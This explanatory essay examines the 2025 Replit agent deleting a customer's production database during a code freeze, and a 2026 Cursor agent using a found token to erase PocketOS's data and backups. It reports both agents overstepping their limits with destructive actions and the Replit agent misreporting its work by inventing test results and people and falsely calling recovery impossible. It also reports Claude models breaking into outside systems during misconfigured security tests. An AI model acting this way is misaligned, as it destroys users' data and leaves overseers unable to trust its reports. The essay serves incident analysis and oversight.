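Training can make admissions more useful. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write a separate report after each answer on whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so admitting a fault did not lower the model's reward. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. Such a report can help a user find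 a broken rule, but it may not explain why the model broke it, which is what Lemkin was asking.

Other users have since received similar confessions. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the X user lifeof_jer described how an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a production database and its attached backups in nine seconds. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had violated. The owner can check that list against the rules the agent had received, but the list doesn't show why those rules failed to stop it.

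### The documentation search

Replit treated the agent's false statement about rollback as the result of missing information and responded by making the agent search the company's documentation. When a user asks a question, such a system finds relevant passages and adds them to the text the model receives, and the model uses the combined text to write its answer.

This was a sensible remedy for ignorance of the rollback feature. Replit had already documented that a rollback reversed database changes, so an agent given that passage would have been much less likely to call a rollback impossible. Lemkin told Nolan that he would now challenge such a claim, but customers shouldn't have to know when to dispute what the product's own assistant tells them.

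The search can still fail. The software may find the wrong passage, or one that doesn't make clear whether it applies to production data. The model may also write something the passage doesn't support, just as it disregarded the order in replit.md. The agent's apparent mistake about the price of planning, for example, came after the fix.

Documentation also contains no facts about a particular project, so the agent could learn from it that Replit saves checkpoints, but not whether the checkpoint from Thursday afternoon still existed. To check its claim that it had destroyed all versions, the agent would have needed to look up the stored checkpoints for Lemkin's app. A better fix would have made the agent do this before answering any question about lost data, and shown the list directly to the user.

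The documentation search does almost nothing to prevent invented test results. The documentation doesn't show whether the agent ran a test or what the result was; that information is in the test program's output. The search does equally little about fictional people, because the documentation doesn't show which executives are real. It could help at the margin, for instance by explaining how to run a test correctly, but a model that misreports a result it has received already has the correct information.

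None of the changes in Masad's public reply addressed this part of Lemkin's complaint. Replit's spokesperson also mentioned better prompts and context to The Cyber Express, but these would mainly help when the model lacks facts. Replit could have displayed the test program's result without passing it through the model, along with the time of the run and the number of tests. It could also have marked records that the agent created, so that users could see when it had added 4,000 new people. Neither measure requires knowing whether the model was deceiving the user.

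### Checking an agent's account

The practical rule is to check what an agent reports against logs and backups, and to treat its explanation as a suggestion of where to look. A log of the commands and a copy of the data come from ordinary software, so they don't change with the tone of the question. For the statements in Lemkin's case, the checks would be:

- **"The tests passed."** Open the output of the test run. Then break the feature deliberately and run the test again. If it still passes, it isn't testing that feature.
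- **"The data is there."** Count the records and look up a few people known to be real. A count alone would not have exposed fictional entries.
- **"Recovery is impossible."** Look for saved versions, ask the company's support staff and, if possible, try a restore on a copy.
- **"I ran this command because I panicked."** Find the command in the log and see what it did. Leave the motive open.

"npm run db:push" is a shortcut for a command that the project defines, so an investigator would need a record of which Drizzle options it included. One option prints every database instruction before carrying it out, another prints the planned instructions without applying them, and a third automatically accepts every warning about data loss. The agent's long apology, as reported, doesn't mention the options.

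The timing of the user's questions also matters. Goedecke advises correcting a model matter-of-factly and moving on, or returning to the point just before the mistake. That is good advice for getting back to work, but rolling back in Replit can destroy evidence because it also reverses the conversation with the agent. A user who has lost data should stop the agent, then save the chat and any command output before restoring an earlier version.

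Many of Replit's customers could not read a database log even if they had one. They can count their own customers and recognise an invented name, but they need Replit to find the command that deleted their data and explain it in ordinary language. When Lemkin asked why his data had gone, the agent answered him, although Replit's staff could have done so from the company's own records.

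## Backups and the recovery of the data

Lemkin could recover his data because Neon, which then hosted Replit's databases, had kept the old versions. The agent's command changed only the current state of the database, and the rollback returned the app to an earlier one.

### Copy-on-write and branches

A database stores its rows in fixed-size blocks called pages. A simple storage system overwrites a page when one of its rows changes, which destroys the old contents. A copy-on-write system writes the changed page elsewhere and keeps the old one for a set period. Neon also keeps the order of the changes. Neon's *WAL S3 Lakebase storage for the era of agents* describes a database as a journal of transactions, and its current state as one of several things a program can derive from that journal.

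Suppose the table of 1,206 executives fills 50 pages and the agent drops it at 14:10. Neon records that the table no longer exists from 14:10 on, but keeps the 50 pages. A program can then request a branch, which is a second database that starts from a past moment and shares its pages with the original. A branch from 14:09 has the pages that were current then, including those 50. Neon can create it almost instantly because it copies no rows. If somebody later edits an executive's row in the branch, Neon writes a new page for the branch, and the original doesn't change.

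Neon's stored history also limits what an agent can destroy with a database password. Neon records a command to delete every row as another entry in the journal, without erasing the history. Erasing it would require removing the whole database from Neon or shortening the period for which Neon keeps old pages, and a program can't do either by sending commands to the database.

### The rollback of July 2025

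Replit announced "time travel" through a project's history on 16 May 2025, two months before the deletion. Five days later Soto (2025), in *Replit App History*, explained on Neon's blog how it worked. Replit could already return code to an earlier version. The new part was that each checkpoint now covered the database as well. When a user previewed a checkpoint from three days earlier, the following happened:

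1. Replit asked Neon for a branch of the database at the exact time of the checkpoint.
2. Neon started a temporary server for the branch and the preview connected to it, so nothing the user did there reached the live data.
3. Replit loaded the code and the agent's memory from the same moment, then built the app and ran it.

If the user decided to roll back for good, Replit put the branch in place of the current database.

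Lemkin's rollback most likely used a database branch, although neither he nor Replit has published the technical details. SFist, however, reported that Replit confirmed a restore "via backup", and heise online also refers to a backup. A backup is usually a separate copy stored elsewhere, whereas a branch depends on the same storage as the live database. The difference didn't affect Lemkin's recovery, because the agent had damaged the data but not the storage.

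The agent's claim that recovery was impossible contradicted both companies' published descriptions of the feature. The documentation that The Stack quoted already covered database changes, and Soto's article had been public for two months.

Neon typically kept the history for seven days. When Lemkin recovered the data on 19 July, the history would have reached back to 12 July, about when he started the project, so nearly everything that had ever been in the database was probably still recoverable. If Gil is right that the agent was overwriting real entries by 13 July, the originals were in the history too, but they were within about a day of expiring. Lemkin would also have lost almost all his work on the app by going back that far.

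The shared database made the recovery easier, but it also made every rollback dangerous for an app with real users. If a builder disliked the afternoon's changes to a page and restored the morning's checkpoint, the rollback would also have erased everything customers had entered since then.

### The snapshot engine

*Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine* (Brewster and Chávez, December 2025) describes how Replit makes the rest of an agent's work reversible. The engine combines versioned databases, instant copies of a project's files, and isolated workspaces where an agent can experiment without changing the original.

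An agent installs packages, edits settings and starts programs, so after a few steps its changes extend well beyond the database tables, as DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026) notes of agents in general. Restoring a table would not undo the other changes.

The part that copies files dates from 2023, when Replit explained it in an article about larger storage limits. Replit divides each project's disk into blocks of 16 mebibytes (about 17 million bytes) and keeps a list of them, called a manifest. It copies a project by copying the manifest. A disk with one gibibyte of data has 64 blocks, so the copy begins as a list of 64 entries. When an agent edits a file in the copy, Replit writes a new version of the block that holds the file, and the two projects still share the other 63.

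A snapshot taken halfway through a change can be useless, because some files will be new and others old. Replit's engineers tested for this by cutting network connections at random, which corrupted file systems within seconds. They solved the problem by saving a new version only when the file system had just finished a set of changes. They also keep older snapshots at increasingly wide intervals, which limits the storage each project needs while leaving several versions to recover from.

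In *Lessons from Replit and Tiger Data on Storage for Agentic Experimentation*, Freedman (2025) notes that with such large blocks, the system may have to write 16 megabytes when a program changes only four kilobytes, about 4,000 times as much. He considers the design well suited to simpler, experimental work but less so to databases that make many small, scattered changes. He was writing for a company that sells a competing system, but his arithmetic follows from the block size. The problem matters less for live data because Replit still keeps production databases on Neon.

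Replit's move from Neon to Helium for development databases also made their recovery less precise. According to Replit, users could restore an old development database on Neon to any moment in its history, but they can restore one on Helium only to a checkpoint. A user who, like Lemkin, loads real contacts before publishing could therefore lose them. If the last checkpoint was at 09:00, the user added the contacts at 10:00 and the agent deleted them at 14:10, a rollback would not recover them.

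### The recovery methods in late 2026

According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the agent makes checkpoints after finishing a feature or testing a change, and before it tries to fix a critical problem. Because there is no fixed schedule, two checkpoints might be ten minutes or most of a day apart.

Replit has changed at least twice whether a rollback includes the database. In July 2025, a rollback included it. By June 2026, a rollback restored the database only if the user selected "Database" among the additional options, so a user who overlooked the option after a deletion would have recovered the old code but not the data. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, as it stood in November 2026, a rollback again restores files, the development database and the agent's memory together. The confirmation window lists all three, which is sensible because customers may never have read about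 the feature.

A checkpoint rollback no longer affects the production database. To recover production data, Replit offers point-in-time restore, which returns the database to its state at any second within a retention period. Supabase's *Database Backups* describes the usual technique. The host keeps a full copy of the database and a log of every later change. To undo a deletion made at 14:10, for example, software starts from the copy and repeats the logged changes up to 14:09:59.

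Replit turns the feature on when it creates a production database and sets the period to seven days. In July 2026, Replit listed the maximum as seven days on its Core plan and 28 on Pro and Teams. The owner of a Pro app now has to select 28 days in the settings, and Replit warns that a longer period uses more storage and costs more. Owners on any plan can also turn the feature off or shorten the period to as little as six hours, which would leave only that long to notice a deletion.

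Since September 2026, more than a year after Lemkin's case, customers on paid plans have also been able to schedule a daily backup, which Replit's *September 4, 2026* (2026) describes as one full restore point a day. Replit makes the backup around midnight and keeps it for seven days on Core, or up to 28 on the higher plans. Daily backups are cheaper than a long period of point-in-time restore, but the owner has to turn them on.

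A user who has lost production data must now know that it has its own recovery tool, find that tool under the advanced database settings, and enter a time. In July 2025, Lemkin needed only the rollback button. Separating the databases has made such a loss less likely, but it has also made recovery more complicated for customers without technical knowledge.

### A deletion at 14:10

Suppose the agent saves a checkpoint of Lemkin's app at 09:00. At 14:10, Lemkin publishes an update with a faulty start-up routine that empties the table of executives. He notices at 15:00. New executives sign up at a rate of 12 an hour, day and night, and the app keeps accepting them after the deletion.

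| Method | What comes back | New sign-ups lost |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint rollback with one shared database, as in July 2025 | Code and live data as of 09:00 | 72, from 09:00 to 15:00 |
| Checkpoint rollback in late 2026 | Code and test data as of 09:00, but no live data | All those from before 14:10 stay missing |
| Point-in-time restore to 14:09:59 | Live data up to the last second before the deletion | 10, from 14:10 to 15:00 |
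| Daily backup | Live data as of about midnight | 180, from midnight to 15:00 |

Point-in-time restore is the best option. Lemkin could also save the last ten people's records by exporting them before the restore and adding them back afterwards. If he forgot to export them, they would be lost when the restore replaced the live data with the older version.

Choosing the time takes some care, because Replit lets a user go further back after a restore but not forward again. If Lemkin entered 14:12, he would find the table still nearly empty and could try 14:09. If he entered 13:09 by mistake, he would lose another hour of sign-ups with no way to return to them. It is therefore safer to start with the latest plausible time and work backwards. In the real case nobody has published even the hour of the deletion, so a user in Lemkin's position might need several attempts. (Restoring a daily backup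 is more forgiving, since Replit keeps the replaced data, but only its support staff can bring it back.)

The restored database would still be connected to the faulty update, and the routine would empty the table again the next time the app started. Replit instructs users to restore the database, then roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish again. With a fault like this one, replacing the published code before restoring the database would be better.

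Code and data can also fail to match even without a destructive routine. If the update had replaced the column "company" with "employer", a database from 14:09:59 would contain only "company". The published app would look for "employer" and produce errors until Lemkin published the older code.

Doing this in two steps is awkward, but combining the steps would bring back the old problem. Builders undo code far more often than they lose live data, and they shouldn't have to lose 72 customers' records to restore an earlier version of a page.

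### A loss noticed on the ninth day

Suppose the deletion happens at 14:10 on 1 June and nobody notices until 15:00 on 10 June. A seven-day restore period reaches back only to 15:00 on 3 June. Lemkin could restore the database to any second since then, but no version would contain the original 1,206 executives' records. Seven days of daily backups wouldn't contain them either. Switching to a 28-day restore period at that point wouldn't help, because the older history would already be gone.

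If he had selected 28 days before 1 June, he could return to the moment before the deletion. But he would lose the records of about 2,600 people who had signed up in the following nine days, unless he exported them first and merged the two sets. Merging is harder than restoring because someone who changed jobs on 5 June, for example, might appear in both sets with different employers.

Users of a busy app would notice an empty table in less than nine days. They could more easily miss a column that has gone blank on a rarely opened page, or a few invented executives among real ones, so an agent that corrupts records gradually can do more lasting harm than one that deletes them all at once.

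Rarely used apps are also less protected, because Neon archives a production database after 24 hours without access and Replit makes no scheduled backups while it is archived. If someone opens such an app after two weeks and loses the data before the next backup at midnight, a seven-day backup schedule may have no backups left. Point-in-time restore should still cover the minutes before the loss, unless the owner has turned it off to save money.

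Removing an entire production database starts a separate seven-day period in which Replit's support staff can recover it. Replit then deletes the database permanently.

### What a restore cannot undo

Restoring a database does not delete any copies strangers made of private contact details that an app showed them. The agent's read-only access to live data creates a similar risk, because the agent could put customers' details into a file or send them to another service without changing the database.

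Restoring a database also cannot undo messages or payments, and it can cause new mistakes with them. If the matchmaking app emails 40 introductions at 11:00 and records each one, later restoring the database to 09:00 would erase the records but leave the emails in people's inboxes, so the app may send all 40 again. A card payment taken at 11:30 would still stand, but the app would lose the order. Replit advises users to consider external integrations before a rollback. In practice, this means comparing the restored data with the email and payment companies' records before letting the app resume.

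Databases that Replit doesn't manage need their own backups. At Supabase, point-in-time restore is a paid add-on, and a customer who relies on daily backups can lose up to a day of data. Supabase's database backups also exclude stored files, so if an agent deleted the executives' photographs, restoring the database would bring back the references to the photographs but not the files themselves.

### Copies beyond the agent's reach

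Lemkin was lucky that the agent used its access to delete the data but not the history from which it could be restored. *Remediation*, an essay by Vanlightly prompted by Lemkin's rollback, has as its other example Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, which deleted a user's files a few days later. When an agent works directly on a user's own files, there may be no service like Neon to restore them, and recovery then depends on whatever copies the user has made.

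A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't use its passwords to delete it. When a Cursor agent deleted a production database and its attached backups in April 2026, the host still had offsite copies for disasters, 6abc reported, and the host has since added a delay before backups are deleted. Replit waits seven days before permanently deleting a removed database, which serves the same purpose. Its data recovery guide lists who may restore a database, but it would be more useful if it also stated whether the agent could ever change the retention settings.

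SaaStr concluded from its own case that companies need recovery procedures that they have checked independently and that don't rely on information from an AI. Such a procedure need not be expensive for an app of this size. About 2,400 records fit in a small spreadsheet, and Lemkin could have exported one every evening to an account whose password wasn't stored in the workspace. He would have needed to keep several evenings' copies, because any export made after the agent added 4,000 fictional people would have included them.

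## The promised postmortem compared with other incident reports

Replit appears never to have published the postmortem that Masad promised on 20 July 2025. More than sixteen months later, its main public accounts of the deletion are still Masad's post, the spokesperson's statement and a 589-word blog article.

### What Replit published

Plushcap summarises seven articles that Replit posted on its blog in July 2025, and only the summary of the 29 July article mentions Lemkin. According to that summary, Replit presented its safeguards as new features and gave the deletion as a reason for them. The summary does not include the times of events or the command that deleted the database. The full article may include more detail, but it is 589 words long and describes four features, which leaves little room for an account of an investigation.

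Fast Company interviewed Masad for an article headlined "What really happened when AI agent wiped Jason Lemkin's database". Its opening, which *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces, says Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code and later returned to find the records gone. This is consistent with the records being deleted between two sessions, but the magazine doesn't attribute the sequence to Replit's logs, so it may come from Lemkin's posts.

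Neither the deletion nor the postmortem comes up in the edited version of Platformer's long interview with Masad, published in 2026. Masad does recall critics who warned that people would build insecure apps without looking at the code. His answer was that "any problem AI could create, AI could solve".

Replit's engineers have since written about the systems involved. Joe Thom's article on migrations, which Plushcap summarises, helps explain the old design but not what the agent did to Lemkin's data. The AI Incident Database marks the case as "Responded", but the response it lists is a Cybernews article that quotes Masad's post.

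Replit may have investigated privately. Masad promised to "conduct" a postmortem, and The Cyber Express reported that one was under way. If Replit finished it but kept it private, Masad did what he literally promised. SaaStr doesn't mention receiving a copy in its article on Replit's response, but it may have written the article before any investigation was complete.

Replit had explained other failures in public. Plushcap lists a 293-word article of 12 June 2023 about a security flaw in single sign-on, which lets people use one login for several services. The title dates the flaw to 6 June, six days earlier. Replit responded faster to the billing error of 11 July 2025, publishing a 1,814-word article two days later. According to Plushcap's summary, the article covered the share of customers affected and their compensation. Much of it concerned the new pricing in general, but it shows that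 Replit could explain a failure quickly and with figures, a week before Masad promised to do so for Lemkin.

### The elements of a postmortem

A full postmortem normally contains:

- **A timeline:** what people and programs did, and when.
- **The impact:** who lost what, and for how long.
- **The causes:** what triggered the failure, and what allowed it to do so much damage.
- **Detection:** how somebody noticed, and how long that took.
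- **Recovery:** what the staff tried, including the attempts that failed.
- **Actions:** what will change, who is responsible for each change, and by what date.

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) is a useful standard because it covers a similar accident caused by a person. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts other people's software projects, accidentally deleted about 300 gigabytes of the company's production database.

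GitLab's primary database served the site, and a secondary one held a copy that could take over if the primary failed. At about 19:00 UTC, the load on the primary began to rise. GitLab suspected spam, and later found that a background job had also been trying to remove the account and data of a GitLab employee whom a troll had reported for abuse. By about 23:00 UTC, the secondary had fallen so far behind that the engineers had to rebuild it by emptying its data directory and copying everything from the primary.

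The copying program then hung without a useful message. It was waiting for the primary to start sending data, which is normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's documentation explained this. At about 23:30, an engineer suspected that files left over from earlier attempts were in the way and ran the command to empty the directory again. This time the engineer was working on the primary by mistake, and stopped the command a second or two after noticing.

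GitLab's daily backups had also been failing, because the backup program was made for version 9.2 of the database software and the database ran on 9.6. The program sent warnings by email, but the receiving server rejected them, so nobody at GitLab knew. A second kind of backup was off for the database servers because staff had assumed the others were enough. GitLab recovered most of its data only because an engineer had copied the database by hand at 17:20 for an unrelated test. Without that copy, it would have lost almost 24 hours of changes instead of about six.

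The copy was on cheap, slow disks, and moving it back took around 18 hours. GitLab estimated that it had permanently lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The projects' code was stored separately and survived.

GitLab looked for the causes using "The 5 Whys", a method in which each answer becomes the subject of the next question. It first asked why the site had gone down, and in five questions traced the outage from the deleted directory back to the troll's abuse report. It then asked why the recovery had taken so long. The eighth and last question in that series was why nobody had tested the backups regularly, and GitLab answered that nobody was responsible for them.

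GitLab looked beyond the engineer's mistake and found that its backups were failing, the alerts about the failures weren't reaching anyone, and nobody was responsible for the backups. Any of these problems could have hurt the company again without that engineer. An investigation that stopped at the mistake would have produced little except advice to be more careful. GitLab also left the engineer's name out of the report. The name had appeared in the public notes during the recovery, with the engineer's consent, and GitLab decided to remove names from such notes in future.

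The report lists 15 improvements. Thirteen have numbered issues in GitLab's issue tracker, including one that tracks the status of all the others. The improvements include changing the command prompt to show engineers which machine they are on and automatically testing whether backups can be restored. But the report gives no deadlines, and one improvement is to "assign an owner" for keeping data safe, so nobody had that job yet. It also gives two different times for the end of the lost period, midnight and 23:30.

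GitLab (2017) published a short notice the day after the accident, promising a fuller explanation "in a few days", and the report followed on 10 February. During the recovery, GitLab also shared its working notes and streamed the work on YouTube to as many as 5,000 viewers, so outsiders could help at once. In EnterpriseDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017), a database specialist who had read the notes described a recently fixed bug that could make copying between databases hang. He wasn't certain that GitLab had hit it, but within a day GitLab had a new possibility to check.

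### What an agent's failure adds

GitLab's engineers could explain afterwards what they had been thinking. An agent's explanation of its own actions is much weaker evidence, because the model may compose it to fit the question. A postmortem of an agent's failure therefore needs the exact commands with their outputs and times, the permissions they ran with, and all the text the model had received. That text includes the deployer's standing instructions, which the user normally can't see.

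It also needs to identify the model and its settings at the moment of the failure. This is harder in Lemkin's case because on 1 July 2025, nine days before he started, Replit announced that users could turn on a more powerful model and "extended thinking", which gives the model more room to reason, for individual requests. This might explain why The Stack reported a mixture of two models and heise online only one. Different models may have run the destructive command and written the apology.

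Finally, engineers can replay an agent's failure many times from the point just before the harmful command, as Wang and colleagues did with their reconstructions. If, for example, Replit had run 100 such replays on a copy of Lemkin's project and the agent had deleted the data in 40, the deletion would have been a fairly likely result of that situation.

Replit could also have tested its fixes by changing one condition at a time. If the agent still deleted the data in 38 of 100 replays after receiving Replit's documentation, the documentation would have made little or no difference. With separate databases, the agent might run the same command just as often but destroy only test data. That would improve safety without making the agent more obedient, and customers should know which of the two improvements they are getting.

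A clean result also has limits. If an agent deletes data in 3 per cent of replays on average, the chance that it deletes nothing in 100 independent replays is:

0.97^100 ≈ 4.8%

Even 100 replays without a deletion can't rule out a deletion rate of nearly 3 per cent. At that rate, an agent in the same situation 1,000 times would delete the data about 30 times.

Wang and colleagues had to guess at parts of Lemkin's case, but Replit could have replayed the real conversation. Its checkpoints already restored the code, the database and the agent's memory together, so it had most of what it needed for a replay. It would have had to act quickly. Neon typically kept a database's history for seven days, so the state just before the deletion would have expired by about 25 July unless Replit saved a separate copy. Model makers also retire old models, which can make a late replay impossible.

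### Replit's public account, item by item

This table compares GitLab's report with everything Replit is known to have made public about the deletion through Masad, the spokesperson and its July articles.

| Element | GitLab, 2017 | Replit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Events from 17:20 UTC onwards, to roughly the half hour | Confirmation of the deletion, with no times |
| Impact | Estimates of lost projects, comments and accounts | No count of records or hours |
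| Causes | Two chains of causes | The single database and the agent's missing documentation |
| Detection | The engineer noticed within seconds | No account by Replit |
| Recovery | Failed backups, seven steps of restoration, time taken | That backups and a restore feature existed |
| Actions | 15, most with a public issue number | Several product changes, most of them since released |
| Commands | The main programs, and what each did | None |
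| Prompts, model and settings | Not applicable | None for Lemkin's sessions |
| Replays | Not applicable | None |

Replit's response is strongest on the changes it made. It released separate databases for new apps the day after Masad's post and Plan Mode within seven weeks, whereas GitLab's report mostly describes planned changes. But Replit's own statements omit when the agent deleted the data, how much it deleted, and how anyone found out.

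Applying GitLab's method to the Replit case soon leads to questions that Replit has not publicly answered. The agent could delete live data because the workspace and the published app shared a database. According to Thom, they shared it because that made schema changes simple. Replit had announced in May that it would separate them, but it has not explained why the agent could still reach live data in July. Nor has it offered any explanation of why the agent ran a destructive command during a freeze.

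Lemkin hesitated because the agent had told him that a rollback was impossible. The agent was wrong, according to Masad, because it lacked the proper documentation. Replit had sold the agent for ten months without giving it that documentation. This may have been an oversight, or Replit may have tried a documentation search and found that it worked badly. An oversight could be addressed with a remedy such as a checklist before each release, while a bad search would call for something like better search software.

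The closest thing to a published analysis of causes is from the customer, SaaStr, which lists five problems: the shared database, the broken freeze, the agent's false statements, its lack of documentation, and the absence of a planning mode. The list is sensible, but SaaStr had no access to Replit's logs, and it repeats as fact the agent's own claim that it "panicked" after seeing empty query results. "It panicked" sounds like a cause but doesn't identify anything to fix. "The engineer was careless" would have had the same problem at GitLab.

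Unlike Replit, GitLab wrote that it would concentrate on recovering from mistakes and showing engineers which machine they were using, rather than on blocking certain commands. GitLab's engineers had to work on the live database, but Replit's agent didn't need access to it while building a new page, so removing the agent's access was the better choice. Replit would still have benefited from GitLab's emphasis on regular practice. A routine test in which the agent had to help a user recover a deleted database would probably have exposed its lack of information about the rollback before Lemkin did.

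### PocketOS

The PocketOS case, nine months later, shows what happens to a postmortem when the agent and the database belong to different companies. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the company's production database and the backups attached to it. Earlier reports of the agent's "confession" identify Crane by his X username, lifeof_jer. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a third company, Railway, hosted the data.

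The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database* gives the sequence as follows:

1. The agent came across a mismatch in credentials, the passwords and keys that programs use.
2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at Railway.
3. It found a token, a kind of password for programs, which PocketOS had not realised would permit this.
4. It sent Railway the command, and the volume turned out to contain the production data and the recent backups.

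The Verge advises some caution because part of this account comes from the agent. The deletion and Railway's acceptance of the command don't depend on what the agent said, but the reason for the command does.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane criticized the systems around the model more than the model's decision. He objected that Railway let a single call erase a volume without confirmation, kept backups on the same volume as the data, and issued tokens with such broad permissions that an agent working in staging could reach production. He added that Railway had been promoting AI coding agents to its customers. These criticisms are specific enough for Railway to check and act on, which makes his post more useful than most public complaints. But Crane was an angry customer who wrote the post roughly a day after the loss, and he could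 not see inside Cursor's software or Railway's.

Accounts of the damage conflict much as they did in Lemkin's case. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), another entry the monitor labels as AI-generated, refers to the deletion of "all backups", a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But the host still had offsite copies, and The Verge reported that the data was eventually recovered. The outage may not have lasted 30 hours, since the subtitle of Crane's post, "A 30-hour timeline", could refer to the time between the deletion and the post.

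ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday. Crane's post is dated 25 April and places the deletion "yesterday afternoon", so it probably happened on Friday 24 April. A joint timeline from Cursor and Railway would have settled details like this.

Railway's response is better documented than Cursor's. According to ChatAI, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied publicly and helped to restore the data within an hour of joining the discussion. Railway has since added a delay before it deletes backups, which protects customers from unwanted deletions, whether caused by an agent, a thief with a stolen token or an employee's mistake. However, only Cursor could show what its agent had read before the deletion and whether its software had any chance to stop the command.

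Separating development from production, Replit's most publicised safeguard, would not have been enough to protect PocketOS. PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, and the agent used a token it had found to reach production. Replit says in its documentation that its agent cannot modify the production database, but that restriction covers only databases Replit manages. An agent on Replit that found a powerful Railway token could probably have sent the same command.

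A planning mode would have helped only if PocketOS had been using it for what looked like a routine task. A documentation search might have shown the agent that deleting a volume also deletes its backups, but only if the agent had searched before the deletion. Replit's most useful measure would have been its seven-day wait before permanently deleting a removed production database. If Railway had had a similar delay, Crane could have asked for the volume back the same afternoon.

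### Anthropic's assessment of its models' break-ins

Replit left open the question of why a model did what it did. Anthropic took up that question in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, which covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but someone had misconfigured the tests and connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

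Anthropic examined the models' behaviour as well as the faulty configuration, though an ordinary postmortem could have covered only the configuration. It judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models did not act as the company intends. They had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

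A comparable assessment of Lemkin's sessions would have distinguished between possible failures by the agent, such as missing the freeze, noticing it but deciding that an exception applied, and not realising that the database was live. Replit could have investigated each one using the full conversation.

However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and a company can be tempted to choose the mildest reading of an ambiguous action. Its conclusion was unflattering, which makes the assessment somewhat more credible, but outsiders would still need the transcripts to check it.

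Of Replit's safeguards, the principle behind its separate databases, keeping tests apart from real systems, would have helped Anthropic most. A model on a test computer with no route to the internet can't attack an outside company, whether or not it treats the test as a simulation. Backups at Anthropic would not have helped the companies whose systems the models entered, and searching Anthropic's documentation might have made the problem worse if the documents also described the test as a simulation.

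### Which firm should report

Four parties may hold part of the evidence when an agent destroys data:

- **The model maker** can test how the model responds to the same text and whether other customers have seen similar behaviour.
- **The agent vendor** has the standing instructions, the conversation and the commands.
- **The host** can show what each command did to the data and the backups.
- **The customer** knows what the data was for and who created the passwords.

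The agent vendor should usually lead the postmortem, because it can match what the model received with what the model then did. The other companies involved, such as the host and the model maker, should add their parts to a single timeline. Otherwise each could publish an accurate account that doesn't explain the incident. For example, the host might correctly report that it received a valid token, while the model maker might correctly report that its customer's software gave the model too much access.

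A vendor can lead an inquiry without taking all the blame, but there are reasonable objections to giving it this role. In the PocketOS case, the most obvious faults to fix were at Railway, and Cursor had no power over how Railway stored backups. A vendor also has an interest in directing attention towards the host, though the host can publish its own findings if it thinks the joint report unfair. Sharing evidence has limits too. A customer's prompts may contain trade secrets or personal data, so the firms would need the customer's permission. Lemkin had already posted much of his conversation and might well have agreed.

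Replit had less reason than most companies to leave the explanation to others. It supplied the agent, the workspace and the customer's access to the database. Anthropic trained the model and Neon stored the data, but Replit chose both companies and designed the connection between them, so it could have written nearly all of the postmortem without waiting for either.

Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that unreliability was "a generational technology issue across all models and companies" that sell agents. If so, even though the model chose the command, other vendors would learn more from an explanation of how Replit had connected an unreliable model to live data than from a model maker's report limited to one model's mistake. In the same article, Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, said that software development should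 never rely on AI guardrails alone, and recommended the controls that professional developers already use.

### Legal duties to report

No rule in force in July 2025 appears to have required Replit to publish a postmortem. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation probably came closest, because it counts the accidental destruction or loss of personal data as a breach. If it applied to SaaStr's records, SaaStr would most likely have been the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and Replit a "processor" acting for it. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The controller then has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk.

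SaaStr could reasonably have concluded that losing business contacts for a day or two posed little risk to the people listed. Even if it had had to notify a regulator, the notice would have covered the type of data, the likely consequences and the remedy. The notice would not have had to be public or explain why an agent ignored a freeze. American state data breach laws mostly concern people who obtain information without permission, so they usually do not cover deletions.

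AI laws would not have helped much either. The European Union's AI Act includes duties to report serious incidents, but none applied yet in July 2025. They are aimed at high-risk systems and the most powerful general models, and at harms such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A matchmaking app going offline for a day or two is far less serious.

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state. It would not have covered Replit as a deployer. It probably didn't require a report about PocketOS either, since the incidents it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic risk. An agent can therefore erase all of a small company's records without any of the firms involved having a clear duty to explain it publicly. Contracts may fill part of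 this gap for large customers, who can insist on a written account within a set number of days, but a person who pays $25 a month doesn't have that bargaining power.

### A quick fix without a long report

There is a serious case for Replit's response. The agent clearly should not have had access to live data, and separating the databases protected customers whether the agent had misread the freeze, forgotten it or run a command by mistake. Any time engineers spent reconstructing the conversation left less for moving existing apps to the safer design, and Replit had only about 65 employees at the start of the year. The loss was also small, since it involved a single unfinished app and the data was recovered.

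Publishing a detailed report is also risky because it could reveal the agent's standing instructions to competitors, help an attacker, expose a customer's data, or provide evidence for a lawsuit. Masad admitted the deletion within two days, but a company that expects trouble from every honest report may be slower to admit its next failure.

These arguments justify fixing the database first, but not dropping the report afterwards. GitLab published a short notice while restoring its service, which it did within a day, and then took another nine days to write the full report. Replit could have followed the same order. It could also have left out private data, as GitLab decided to do with engineers' names, and described its instructions to the agent without printing them in full.

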